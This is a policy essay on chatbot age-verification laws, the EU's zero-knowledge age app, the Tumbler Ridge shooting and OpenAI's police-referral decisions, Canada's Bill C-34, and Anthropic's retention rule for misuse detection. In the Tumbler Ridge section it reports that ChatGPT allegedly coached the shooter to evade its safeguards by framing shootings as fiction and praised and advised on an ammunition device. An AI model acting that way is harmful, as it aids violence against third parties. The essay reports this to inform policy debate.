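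These deaths are a powerful reason to stop chatbots from encouraging suicide but a weaker reason to check ages, because a company can remove that behaviour for adults too without taking anything of value from them. The case for age checks rests more on features that may harm teenagers but some adults want, such as simulated friendship and romance. James Steyer of Common Sense Media, which supported the bill, says that three in four teenagers use AI companions and that nobody under 18 should use unsafe ones. The New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill* also quotes him calling for "privacy-protective" age assurance.

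The sponsor of California's law, Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, calls its approach "privacy-first". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1856 (Wicks)* (2026) supports that description, noting that document checks could send a person's ID to dozens of platforms and that behavioural and biometric checks need a lot of data. The committee also says that the signal stops developers from turning "a blind eye" to children. The signal can do that only if the age entered is honest, but it would close this loophole for children whose parents set up their phones correctly.

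EFF rejects age verification in any form. It argues that stored documents attract hackers, that checks could link a person's conversations to their identity, that people who need anonymity will stay away, and that small developers cannot afford the cost. Discord's breach supports the first objection. New York's deletion rule reduces that risk but does not remove it. A small developer can avoid the expense by leaving the features out, though that is little help if it sells companionship.

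EFF made those arguments against the GUARD Act, and they apply less directly to California's law, which doesn't require anyone to show a document. EFF dropped its opposition to AB 1856 after legislators removed the website provisions and exempted open-source systems. But it still considers the original law a threat to anonymity, privacy and security, and part of a wave of proposals that encourage age verification.

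The most plausible version of that worry is that California might later require proof of age when a device is set up. Legislators will come under pressure to do so if many children enter false ages, and the channel for sending the result to every app will already exist. Apple, Google or their contractors could then be checking the documents of nearly everyone who buys a phone. A credential that proves only that someone is over 18 could reduce the data involved, and the European Union is already building an app to provide one.

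## The European Union's age-verification app and zero-knowledge proofs

The European Commission has designed an app that lets people prove they are over 18 without telling a website their name or date of birth. An issuer, such as a government agency, checks a person's age and puts signed credentials on their phone. In the most private version, the phone sends the website a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a credential, without sending the credential itself. Even if the issuer and the website compared records, they could not tell from the proof who had visited.

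The Commission publishes specifications and sample code for the app but does not run it. Each country builds its own version, either as a separate app or as part of a digital identity wallet. *O que é preciso saber sobre a App de Verificação de idade* (Ververis, 2026) reports that the Commission asked every member state to do this by the end of 2026.

### How a person proves their age

The European Commission's *Threat Model* and Biometric Update's *Breaking down the European Commission’s white label age verification app* (2026) describe a process with four steps:

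1. The user enrols with an issuer. They can log in with a national electronic ID, or scan a passport or identity card and take a video selfie, which software compares with the photo on the document. Countries may also let people enrol through a banking app or at a counter.
2. The issuer signs a batch of credentials, normally 30, and the app stores them. Each contains the statement "over 18" and expires within three months. The app keeps no name, birth date or photo.
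3. A website asks whether the user is over 18. The app shows which site is asking, and the user approves with a PIN, fingerprint or face scan.
4. The phone sends a credential or a proof, and the site checks it against the EU's published list of approved issuers. The site does not contact the issuer, so the issuer does not find out where the user went.

The system handles most of its personal data during enrolment. When the developers demonstrated the app in April 2026, the phone compared the selfie with the passport and sent nothing to a server. But the European Commission now tells countries not to launch with that method, because the phone's owner could tamper with the check and the issuer would have no independent evidence that it took place. A country that accepts passports therefore needs a server to help check the document and the face. The Commission advises issuers to discard document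 images as soon as they have issued the credentials. Users must enrol again at least every three months, so an issuer may handle the same passport four times a year.

The European Commission's *Age Verification Profile* includes a sample of the credential stored on the phone. It contains the statement "age_over_18: true", a random number, the credential's validity dates, a public key for the phone and the issuer's signature. The phone keeps the matching private key and uses it to sign a new random number from the website at each check. Someone who copies the credential without the private key therefore can't use it.

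The website's request specifies the type of credential and a single item, "age_over_18", with a flag indicating that the site does not intend to keep the answer. The flag does not prevent the site from storing whatever it receives.

### Three levels of protection

A credential without a name on it can still identify someone. Suppose Marta shows the same credential to a dating app and a gambling site. Both companies receive the same random number, phone key and signature, which no other credential shares. If they compare records, they will know that the same person visited both, and if Marta gave the dating app her name, the gambling site can learn it too.

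Batches of single-use credentials prevent this. Each of Marta's 30 credentials has its own random number, key and signature, and the app deletes each one after use. The issuer also has to make the dates less precise. The sample credential gives the time of signing to the second, and if all 30 credentials had the same time, websites could easily recognise them as one person's.

Thirty credentials over three months allow about one check every three days. If websites asked Marta for proof every day, she would run out within a month and have to enrol again. If the app reused old credentials instead, her visits would become linkable again.

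A batch does not protect Marta if the issuer and a website cooperate. The issuer knew who she was when it made all 30 signatures. If the issuer kept copies with her name and the gambling site forwarded the credential it had received, the issuer could look her up. EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups, argues in *Why the EU age-verification tool does not solve privacy concerns* (2026) that batches alone therefore do not preserve privacy.

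The European Commission rates the remaining risk as low, because an issuer has no duty to keep copies and one that secretly did so would be breaking the rules. EDRi wants the specification to forbid issuers from storing any permanent information about a credential, instead of merely not requiring it. That seems sensible, because a court or an intruder can't obtain records the issuer never kept, though a government could still order it to start keeping copies.

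With a zero-knowledge proof, the website never receives the credential, so it has nothing that the issuer could match.

| What the website receives | Can two websites link visits? | Can the issuer and a website identify the visitor? |
|---|---|---|
| The same signed credential every time | Yes | Yes, if the issuer kept a copy |
| A different credential from a batch each time | No, if the app never reuses one | Yes, if the issuer kept copies |
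| A new zero-knowledge proof each time | No | No |

The table covers only the data in the age check. At every level, an IP address or a login can still link visits.

### Proving that Marta is over 18

When Marta opens a website for adults, the site sends her phone a fresh random number, and the phone signs the number with its private key. The phone could then send the site this signature and her credential. That would prove she is old enough, but it would also give the site data that the issuer could recognise.

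Instead, the phone commits to these values. A commitment works like a sealed envelope: the site cannot read what is inside, and the phone cannot change it afterwards. The phone then proves four things about the hidden values:

- The approved issuer signed the credential.
- The credential contains the item "over 18", and its value is "true".
- The private key that signed the site's random number matches the public key in the credential.
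- The credential is within its period of validity.

The third statement ties the proof to Marta's phone without revealing the phone's public key, which would otherwise work as a tracking number.

To make such a proof possible, programmers turn the four checks into a long list of equations, called a circuit. The hidden values satisfy every equation if Marta's credential is genuine, but fail at least one if it is forged. The site could test this by asking random questions that each combine many equations. The phone mixes random numbers into its answers so that they reveal nothing about the hidden values.

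A phone with a forged credential could answer correctly only by luck. If each question exposed a forgery only half the time, the chance of passing 40 questions would be about one in a trillion. In practice, the phone calculates the questions from its own commitment instead of waiting for them, and sends everything in one message. It does this with a hash function, a formula whose output it cannot predict or steer.

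The site checks that the answers fit the commitment, the issuer's public key and the random number it sent. It also checks that the phone used an approved circuit, since an unapproved circuit might leave out the age check. Together, these checks establish that the visitor's phone holds a valid "over 18" credential. If Marta returns tomorrow, her phone will produce a new proof, and the site cannot use that proof to recognize her as a returning visitor.

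The profile uses a proof system designed by Matteo Frigo and abhi shelat of Google. In their 2024 paper, *Anonymous credentials from ECDSA*, they reported that a phone could generate a proof for this type of credential in about 1.2 seconds. A proof about a signature alone took 60 milliseconds. Their system works with a type of signature that issuers and phones already use, so neither needs new hardware.

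Two security organisations and an academic panel reviewed the system in 2025, and later releases fixed the problems they found, according to the European Commission. If someone finds a serious flaw, countries can switch off the zero-knowledge proofs and use batches instead. Age checks would continue, but with weaker protection against a dishonest issuer.

### What the released app does

The app does not yet implement everything in its specification. Biometric Update reported that zero-knowledge proofs were ready to activate on Android but unfinished on iPhones when Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced in April 2026 that the app was technically ready. iPhone users were to get batches of single-use credentials instead. EFF later found that the proofs were on only in a demonstration build that was closed to most people.

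According to the European Commission's *EU Age Verification Blueprint*, zero-knowledge proofs are now mandatory, with plain credentials as a fallback. Websites must accept the fallback so that they do not exclude people whose phones cannot produce a proof. Before the Commission strengthened the specification in August, it only recommended proofs, and EDRi quotes that older wording in its criticism.

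France, Denmark, Greece, Italy, Spain, Cyprus and Ireland are piloting the system during 2026 before making it available, according to the European Commission, which does not list any country as having launched it. EDRi reports that several governments do not intend to follow the specification, so the protection people get may depend on where they live.

Researchers found security flaws soon after the April announcement. EDRi describes an independent review that found serious but basic problems in the demonstration app. EFF reports that a researcher quickly built a Chrome extension that could pass checks repeatedly with the same "over 18" token. EFF does not report a fix.

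The revised design partly defends against this kind of attack. Each request contains a fresh random number, so a recorded answer can't be reused. But an extension that held a credential and its private key could still sign every new number. The August revision therefore requires issuers to confirm that a request comes from a genuine copy of the app before they issue credentials. The European Commission describes its code as a reference, not a finished product, and leaves the countries to add protection against tampering. Its low and medium risk ratings are based on the assumption that they do this correctly.

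### Who could still trace a user

Under the EU protocol as written, websites don't contact the issuer during a check, so EFF's argument that issuers could track every use of a credential doesn't apply to it. Iain Corby, director of the Age Verification Providers Association, replies that EFF is criticising bad deployments of a sound technology.

The objection is stronger if the same organisation issues the credentials and supplies the app, which EDRi says the blueprint recommends. The app needs the name of the site requesting proof so that it can show it to the user. A government that controlled both the credentials and the app could change the app to report those names, and no proof sent to the website would prevent this. Outsiders could look for such a change if the code were public, but EDRi says that Denmark's app includes proprietary code on the user's phone.

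Corby's association recommends audits against international standards. An audit would help, but it covers only the version the auditors examined, and the maker could change the app in the next update.

IP addresses can also link a user's enrolment to her visit to a site, despite the proof. If Marta enrols from her home connection and opens an adult site two minutes later, the issuer and the site both record the same address at about the same time. Bellovin suggests contacting issuers over Tor, a network that hides a user's address, but few people use Tor. A large pool of stored credentials reduces the problem by separating enrolment from use, but the site still receives the user's address.

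Data protection authorities have mostly focused on what each party can learn rather than on the mathematics used. The Age Verification Providers Association credits France's authority, the CNIL, with pioneering "double-blind" age checks, in which the age provider does not know which service the person is visiting and the service does not know who the person is. Batches meet that description as long as the issuer and the website do not compare records, and zero-knowledge proofs meet it even if they do.

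Neither method limits how often websites ask for proof of age, and Alexis Hancock's objection that no governance keeps the answers out of a profile applies to both. EFF also notes that little restricts what a verifier may demand where there is no comprehensive privacy law. The EU has such a law, and Lueks and colleagues explain that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, wants age checks to be proportionate to the risk. An authority could presumably act against a recipe site that demanded proof of age.

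It might struggle to find such a site, however, because websites do not have to register before using the app. The European Commission chose this to keep the system simple and open, reasoning that a dishonest site would learn only one anonymous fact. That reasoning is good for someone who is just browsing, but less convincing for someone who is logged in, because the site can attach the fact to their account.

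### Lending a credential

A website can confirm that a phone holds an adult's credential, but not that an adult is using it. A parent can approve a check for a child sitting beside them, and a child who knows the parent's PIN can approve one alone. An adult can also enrol on a child's phone, which gives the child up to three months of access without further help.

Scanning the user's face at every check would prevent much of this, but the European Commission rejected that as a disproportionate invasion of privacy and instead tries to stop large-scale lending. The default method requires the phone to be near the browser, so an adult cannot approve a stranger's check from another city. Issuers should also limit how many batches one person can get and look for people who enrol on many devices. To do this, they need a temporary record of who enrolled and when, but not copies of the credentials.

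Zero-knowledge proofs make large-scale lending of credentials harder to detect. If thousands of teenagers used one adult's leaked credential and private key, a site that received plain credentials could notice the same signature recurring, but with zero-knowledge proofs every visit would look unrelated. The limit of 30 may not help either, since a phone can make many proofs from one credential. The best safeguard is to keep the private key in a secure chip from which software can't copy it. The Commission still allows phones without such a chip because it judged that excluding their owners would be worse than the risk.

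Bellovin describes a different deterrent to sharing credentials, from a scheme by Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya. Anyone who shares the private key for one site also gives away the key to their main credential. This deters people only if the main credential is valuable, for example because it also opens a bank account or proves the right to work. But giving it those uses makes function creep more likely, and a government could cut someone off from all those uses at once by revoking the credential.

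The EU's separate app avoids this danger because its credentials prove only age, but that also means an adult risks little by lending them. If countries put the age check in a wallet with a driving licence and other documents, people will have more reason to guard their phones, but the wallet would bring the risk of function creep that Bellovin describes.

### People and phones left out

Bellovin considers access to identity documents the biggest obstacle, and better cryptography does not remove it. One example in the 2025 paper is "Chris", an older person in the rural United States who does not drive. To get a credential, Chris might first have to find an old birth certificate and then persuade an adult child to drive 80 kilometres or more to a government office. Chris might also have to explain to the child that the credential was for watching pornography. People in countries with digital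 national ID cards, such as Estonia, can get a credential much more easily.

EDRi adds that the EU system will exclude people who have no suitable smartphone or do not want a face scan, although someone with a national electronic ID may be able to avoid the scan. People who rely on library computers often have no secure place to keep a private key. Websites could offer these people another method, but Rescorla and colleagues note that many of the most private designs are not widely available. Someone who cannot use the app may therefore have to upload a document to a website or its contractor.

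The app also increases people's dependence on Apple and Google. A French article, *L'application européenne de vérification d'âge sur les RS*, objects that the app requires everyone to use Android or iOS. The design also depends on the operating system and browser being trustworthy, and on the phone's hardware to protect keys. The Commission gives Google's Play Integrity and Apple's App Attest as examples of ways to confirm that the app is genuine. An adult with a valid passport might fail such a test if their phone runs a version of Android without Google's services.

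That person may struggle to find out whom to complain to, because the issuer, the app's developer, the phone maker and the website each control part of the check. Ma and colleagues found that research on age checks rarely identifies who is responsible when a check wrongly excludes a child, or what the child can do about it.

### More checks once they are cheap

The app could make age checks cheaper for websites than the roughly 6p per check that British services typically paid in 2025. The Age Verification Providers Association expects any fees in the EU system to be charged mainly when a credential is issued, not each time someone uses it. Once a website has connected to the system, it would have little financial reason not to ask every visitor for proof of age.

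The Commission first presented the app as a tool for adult content and purchases, such as pornography, gambling and alcohol. In September 2026 it proposed the EU KIDS Act, which would extend age checks to social media, app stores, games and AI services (Burt, 2026, *EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance*). If a chatbot provider only needs to know whether a user is an adult, the app would reveal less than OpenAI's current arrangement, in which Persona gives OpenAI a date of birth or an estimated age.

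The EU also plans to ban children under 13 from social media and use the app to check ages, according to CNA's *How the EU's age-verification app for children would work* (2026). With a limit of 13, both teenagers and adults would need credentials. In April the developers presented thresholds of 15, 16 and 18, so issuers would have to provide a new kind of credential to 13- and 14-year-olds, some of whom have no identity document.

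EDRi reports that Belgium is considering requiring people to provide their legal identity, not just their age, before using social media, and that Austria is considering the same for video-sharing platforms. Zero-knowledge proofs would not keep people anonymous under such a law, because the website would be entitled to their names. A country whose residents already had identity wallets could introduce the requirement with relatively little new technology.

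## The Tumbler Ridge shooting and reports to the police

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar shot dead eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, and then killed herself. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account over conversations involving gun violence but did not report her to the police. Victims' families and the provincial government are suing the company over its decision not to report her. A Canadian bill would have a regulator advise chatbot companies on when to contact the police.

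A company that is required to report dangerous users has to judge what people intend, so it must search everyone's conversations to find the few who mean harm.

### From the first flag to the shooting

In a letter of 26 February to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote that an automated system had detected the account in June 2025 and that staff had then reviewed it (O'Leary, 2026). The reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer her, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

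The plaintiffs dispute that the staff saw it this way. They claim that two employees who reviewed the account believed Van Rootselaar posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). British Columbia's lawsuit alleges that company leaders rejected that advice (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). No court has tested these claims. If they are true, the scanning and the human review both worked, and better detection would not have changed the outcome.

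Van Rootselaar opened a second account after the ban. On 10 February she killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but the company found the second account only after her name became public. It then reported the account to the police.

The magazine Mother Jones later published what it said were parts of her conversations. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) summarises two of its reports. In one, ChatGPT told her how to get round its safeguards by describing mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical. In the other, it called an ammunition device she had 3D-printed "super cute" and later advised her on improving it. If these reports are accurate, ChatGPT's answers were part of the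 failure. A company can train a chatbot to refuse everyone weapons advice without knowing who they are or reporting them to the police.

### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary told the minister that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible, because a user planning violence may never mention the target, the means or the timing. Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. The company also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds at which its software flags violence.

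O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer to the police the account it banned in June 2025. This claim is easier to make now that the outcome is known. It would be more useful to know how many other accounts OpenAI would refer under the new criteria, but the letter does not include that number.

OpenAI began changing its referral protocol several months before the letter, and so before the shooting. If it had applied the looser criteria to accounts it had already banned, it might have referred Van Rootselaar to the police in time. But re-examining old cases would require companies to keep banned users' conversations for longer.

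### What each step exposes

| Step | Whose data | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated scan | Every user's conversations | Software |
| Human review | Flagged users' conversations | Company staff, sometimes with expert help |
| Ban and detection of new accounts | Banned users' identifying details, compared with those of new users | Software, and staff if there is a match |
| Referral | The name and conversations of a user judged dangerous | Police |

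The scan affects the most people but intrudes least on each of them, since no person reads most of the conversations. Human review is more intrusive. When someone has told a chatbot about violent thoughts, perhaps because they could not face telling a person, a stranger reads what they wrote.

Enforcing a ban takes more data, even though a ban looks like the mildest response. To recognise someone who comes back, a company has to keep something that identifies them, such as a phone number, payment card or device, and compare it with every new account. O'Leary did not say which details OpenAI uses. A ban also stops the company from seeing how a person it considers dangerous uses its service, unless it recognises their next account.

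A referral to the police exposes the fewest people but has the most serious consequences for each of them. The police need enough information to find the person, and once they have it, the company cannot control who else sees it or how long the police keep it. A mistaken referral may send an officer to the home of someone who was writing a crime novel.

OpenAI introduced alerts to parents after it had banned Van Rootselaar's first account. Parents have no power of arrest, and a parent who knows the child can often dismiss a false alarm without creating a police record. But an alert could endanger a teenager who is distressed about a violent parent. The alerts were also slow and unreliable in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests.

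### Ten attackers among 100 million users

Mass violence is so rare that even a very accurate detector would mostly flag harmless people. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, ten of whom will go on to attack someone, and a detector flags all ten but also wrongly flags 0.01% of the others. That is about 10,000 harmless people. If the company reported every flagged user to the police, they would investigate about a thousand people for each attacker they found.

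Human review can greatly improve these odds. Reading 10,000 accounts at half an hour each takes 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of one person's work, which a large company can easily afford. If the reviewers dismiss 99% of the false alarms and recognise nine of the ten attackers, they refer 109 people to the police. About one in twelve of those people is dangerous, and police act on weaker tips than that.

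Reviewers are good at catching errors that come from reading a passage out of context, such as when a threat is a song lyric, a question about explosives is for a chemistry course, or a massacre is a scene in a novel. They are much less able to tell an angry teenager who will never act from one who will, because the two may write the same things. The evidence that would distinguish them, such as access to a gun or earlier police visits to the house, is usually outside the conversation. Reviewers also never see the attackers whom the software missed, and even when they correctly dismiss an alert, they have already read the conversation.

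The two kinds of mistake also affect the company very differently. A missed attacker brings lawsuits and news coverage, while a harmless person questioned by the police may never learn why the police came. After Tumbler Ridge, reviewers have a reason to refer more people when in doubt. If they dismissed only 90% of the false alarms in the example, they would refer about 1,000 harmless people to find the same nine attackers.

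Suicide presents a different problem because enough users discuss it to overwhelm reviewers. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It then had 800 million weekly users, so this was about 1.2 million people a week. Spending ten minutes on each person would require about 5,000 full-time staff. Referring even 1% of them to the police would mean 12,000 visits a week to people in distress, most of whom would be better served by a counsellor. In August 2025 OpenAI had said that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

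### The case for a duty to report

British Columbia makes the argument for reporting in its lawsuit: "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy." (The RCMP is Canada's national police force, which also investigated the shooting.) A call that prevents a massacre has an enormous benefit, and OpenAI's staff had already read the conversations by the time the company had to decide whether to make one. A referral would have compromised the privacy of one more person, whom the company considered dangerous enough to ban.

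The closest legal model comes from psychotherapy. In 1969 a student at the University of California killed Tatiana Tarasoff after telling a university psychologist that he intended to. The psychologist had alerted the campus police, but they let the student go, and nobody warned Tarasoff. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines, or should determine, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. California later narrowed therapists' liability to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim.

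Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, argues that OpenAI had a similar duty because ChatGPT acted like a therapist for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI replied in a November 2026 motion that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law, McIntyre reports.

That reply may succeed in court, but other differences matter more than the licence. A therapist has perhaps a few dozen patients, chooses to treat them, meets them and can question them about a threat. OpenAI's staff have only a transcript, and the user may have been role-playing. A therapist also has options short of calling the police, such as seeing the patient again the next day. These differences make a reviewer's judgment less reliable than a therapist's, which is a reason to require stronger evidence before reporting a user to the police. They are a weaker reason to impose no duty at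 all once trained staff have concluded that a threat is real.

It is harder to decide what should trigger the duty to report. If a company must report only the threats it knows about, it can avoid the duty by not looking for them. The "actual knowledge" standard in American children's privacy law gives companies the same incentive not to learn users' ages. If legislators instead require a search for threats, companies will have to scan every conversation. A compromise would let companies decide whether to scan, and penalise them only for ignoring a threat that their own reviewers had judged credible. This rule would have covered Tumbler Ridge if the plaintiffs are right about the reviewers, but it would make companies wary of letting reviewers record their judgments.

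### Transparency instead of more reports

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, opposes lowering the threshold for reporting. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, he accepts that with hindsight a report would have been better than a ban alone. But he distinguishes rules about what a chatbot may tell users from rules that make companies monitor what users tell it. If the threshold is too low, innocent people could face police investigations "or worse". The same logic would presumably apply to emails, text messages and documents stored online, since technology companies handle those too.

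Geist would first require companies to publish their standards for escalating a case and annual totals of their disclosures to police. If the standards then looked too strict, the government could develop uniform ones. Solomon had to summon executives to Ottawa to learn how OpenAI made these decisions, which supports Geist's case for publication.

Publishing the total number of reports exposes no user, and OpenAI already does this for child sexual abuse material, which American law requires companies to report when they find it. OpenAI counted about 75,000 such reports in the first half of 2025. O'Leary promised the minister "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement" but did not say how many referrals OpenAI had made for violence.

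The public could learn little from the number of referrals alone, because fifty a year could mean that OpenAI is careful or that it misses most threats. The public would also need to know how many accounts reviewers considered and how many referrals the police found worth pursuing, which the police would have to report back. Transparency also works slowly. If OpenAI had published its threshold in 2024, critics might have persuaded the company to lower it before June 2025, or they might have praised its restraint.

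### Whether people hold back

Even if nobody is wrongly reported, monitoring could do harm by discouraging people from talking about violent or suicidal thoughts, because someone who keeps silent cannot be talked down or directed to a helpline.

A 2014 experiment by Gale Lucas and colleagues, *It's Only a Computer*, comes close to testing this. Participants answered personal questions from a virtual interviewer. Those who believed a computer controlled it were less afraid of disclosing things, and showed more sadness, than those who believed a person did. Telling ChatGPT's users that staff may read their conversations would move their beliefs closer to the second group's, though for most users the chance of a human reader is tiny.

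Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects*, published in 2016, examined traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles related to terrorism. Visits dropped after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's disclosures made American internet surveillance front-page news. Reading about terrorism is lawful, so at least some of the readers who stayed away were probably harmless.

The most worrying evidence comes from a 2014 comparison of American states, in which the economist Griffin Edwards found that laws requiring therapists to warn about dangerous patients were associated with about 5% more homicides. Patients may have stopped confiding in therapists, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. A comparison of states can't rule out other causes, and one study is too little to conclude that such duties kill people, but it is enough to make the benefit of a reporting duty uncertain.

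None of this research involved chatbots that can refer users to the police. OpenAI could provide better evidence by publishing how the share of users who discuss suicide or violence changed after news of its referral practices spread in February 2026. It would need to publish only totals, though changes to ChatGPT over the same months would complicate the comparison.

Van Rootselaar's behaviour suggests that monitoring does little to deter some dangerous users. She returned after a ban and, if Mother Jones is right, learned to disguise her requests as fiction. A worried person with no plan to hurt anyone has less reason to evade monitoring and may stop talking instead.

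### Lawsuits over the missed warning

The mother of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old whom Van Rootselaar shot in the head and neck, filed the first suit in March 2026, in British Columbia's Supreme Court, according to Patriquin's *Mother of 12-year-old Tumbler Ridge shooting victim sues OpenAI* (2026). Seven families sued in California in April, and 30 people who had been at the school followed in September, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the September suits, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province filed its own suit later that month.

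By 19 November, OpenAI was asking a federal judge to dismiss all 41 suits before the court. It argues that it had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier written to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company did not alert the police.

OpenAI also asked the court to keep the chat logs sealed, citing British Columbia's privacy law, the police investigation and the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts the disclosure of electronic communications. On 3 December the judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, rejected these arguments and ordered the logs released on 8 December, except for the conversations about weapons and explosives. Corley noted that the province opposed sealing the logs and that nobody in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest.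 OpenAI had also failed to show that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT.

In this case, accepting the privacy argument would have protected OpenAI as much as its dead user, because the logs are evidence of how ChatGPT behaved. But the ruling also shows that stored conversations can be used for more than their original purpose. OpenAI kept these records to run a chatbot, then used them to enforce its usage policy. They later became evidence and will soon be public.

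Courts can also order companies to hand over the conversations of people who have done nothing wrong. In an unrelated copyright case, a judge ordered OpenAI to give newspaper companies 20 million ChatGPT logs with identifying details removed, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). If companies keep logs longer for safety purposes, future litigants can request more of them.

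### What the privacy commissioners examined

In May 2026, Canada's federal privacy commissioner and its counterparts in Alberta, British Columbia and Quebec published a joint investigation of OpenAI. All four found that the company had violated privacy laws, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI violated Canadian privacy laws, federal and provincial watchdogs say*. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada concluded that OpenAI's initial collection of personal information for training was "overbroad and therefore inappropriate" because it included sensitive material from sources such as social media and discussion forums. The investigation focused on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and concerned training data, so it does not settle whether OpenAI should have reported Van Rootselaar.

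British Columbia's commissioner opened a separate investigation in June, after OpenAI failed to provide information about its policies and its applications' interactions with Van Rootselaar. According to La Presse Canadienne's *OpenAI conteste une décision concernant la tuerie de Tumbler Ridge* (2026), the commissioner ordered the company in September to produce the information, and OpenAI asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order. The investigation concerns how ChatGPT uses personal information in its answers, including whether those answers might influence behaviour. The commissioner could find that ChatGPT should make less use of what troubled people tell it, while the province argues in California that OpenAI should have acted on such information.

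### Canada's Bill C-34

The federal government introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June 2026. It would create a Digital Safety Commission and impose duties on large social media and chatbot services. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) would require the commission to issue guidelines on when a company "should notify" the RCMP, but it would not require companies to report users to the police.

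The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" of someone causing death or serious injury. This is a much lower threshold than "credible and imminent planning", since it requires no plan or imminent threat. In the earlier example, a reviewer could reasonably suspect a risk from all 109 people referred and from many of those dismissed. The commission could set a stricter standard within that wording, and it must take privacy and freedom of expression into account.

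The bill also states that nothing in it requires companies to search proactively for harmful content. This protects users from compulsory scanning, but because the duty to report depends on what a company knows, a company that does not look will rarely have anything to report. Another provision may weaken the protection, because software has to assess every message to comply with it. If a user expresses an intention to kill, seriously injure or harm themselves, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct them to a crisis service where they can talk to a human.

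Interrupting a conversation is nonetheless far less intrusive than a referral. It does not require the user's name, and no employee has to read anything. A novelist interrupted by mistake loses a few minutes. But interruption relies on the user to accept help, which someone set on violence may not do. The bill also requires companies to keep all records needed to judge their compliance, and a company's safest way to prove that its chatbot interrupted the right conversations would be to keep the conversations.

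Bill C-34 would give chatbot users less privacy protection than people who message each other on social media. The bill excludes private messages from its duties, and the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* describes this as a way to preserve privacy. The exclusion does not extend to chatbots, although people may tell a chatbot things they would not tell a friend.

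The bill adopts part of Geist's proposal. Companies would have to publish safety plans that describe how, and how often, they report serious risks to the police, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34*. But when social media companies tell users what they did about flagged content, they would not be allowed to mention a report to the police. This prevents a suspect from destroying evidence, but it also leaves a harmless person who was reported unable to correct the mistake.

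British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the bill fell short of what the province wanted (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). An Epoch Times article on the bill's AI provisions instead objects that the duties are unclear and the penalties reach 3% of a company's global revenue. Unclear duties and large penalties may well lead companies to report too many people, even if the guidelines are formally voluntary.

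On 19 October the justice minister tabled a statement on how the bill might affect constitutional rights. The Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists protection against unreasonable search among those rights. A company that reports a user on its own initiative is not usually conducting a search on the state's behalf. But the more precisely a government body tells companies what to pass on, the easier it is to argue that they are searching on the state's behalf.

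Both the guidelines and a firmer duty would depend on the company having kept the conversations, but some business customers use the same models under contracts that forbid the provider from keeping any.

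## Anthropic's 30-day retention rule and the systems that replaced it

Until June 2026, a bank or law firm could use Anthropic's most capable models under a zero data retention contract, which meant Anthropic did not keep the customer's prompts and responses after processing them. On 9 June Anthropic withdrew that option for its most capable models and required customers to let it store their conversations for 30 days. It argued that some misuse can be detected only when software analyses many requests and accounts together.

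Many regulated companies would not accept the rule. OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August, and Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September. In both systems, the customer controls the stored conversations while the provider's software searches them for misuse. Anthropic's 30-day rule still applies to customers who don't qualify for its new system.

### Why checking single requests is not enough

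A provider that keeps no data can still use software to check each request as it arrives and refuse harmful ones, but it cannot compare a request with one from the day before. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Either question on its own could come from a systems administrator.

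Real attacks can be much larger. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation that targeted roughly 50 organisations, which Anthropic disclosed in September. An AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. In other cases the attacker uses a company's stolen login, and only a change from that company's normal behaviour reveals the theft.

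Linking requests helps because weak evidence adds up. Suppose a service has a million accounts, 100 of which belong to attackers, and its software marks 10% of attackers' requests as suspicious but only 1% of everyone else's. If the service flags every account with one suspicious request, it will have flagged about 63% of the innocent accounts once each account has made 100 requests. If it uses the same software but flags only accounts with at least eight suspicious requests out of 100, it will flag about 79 attackers' accounts and eight innocent ones.

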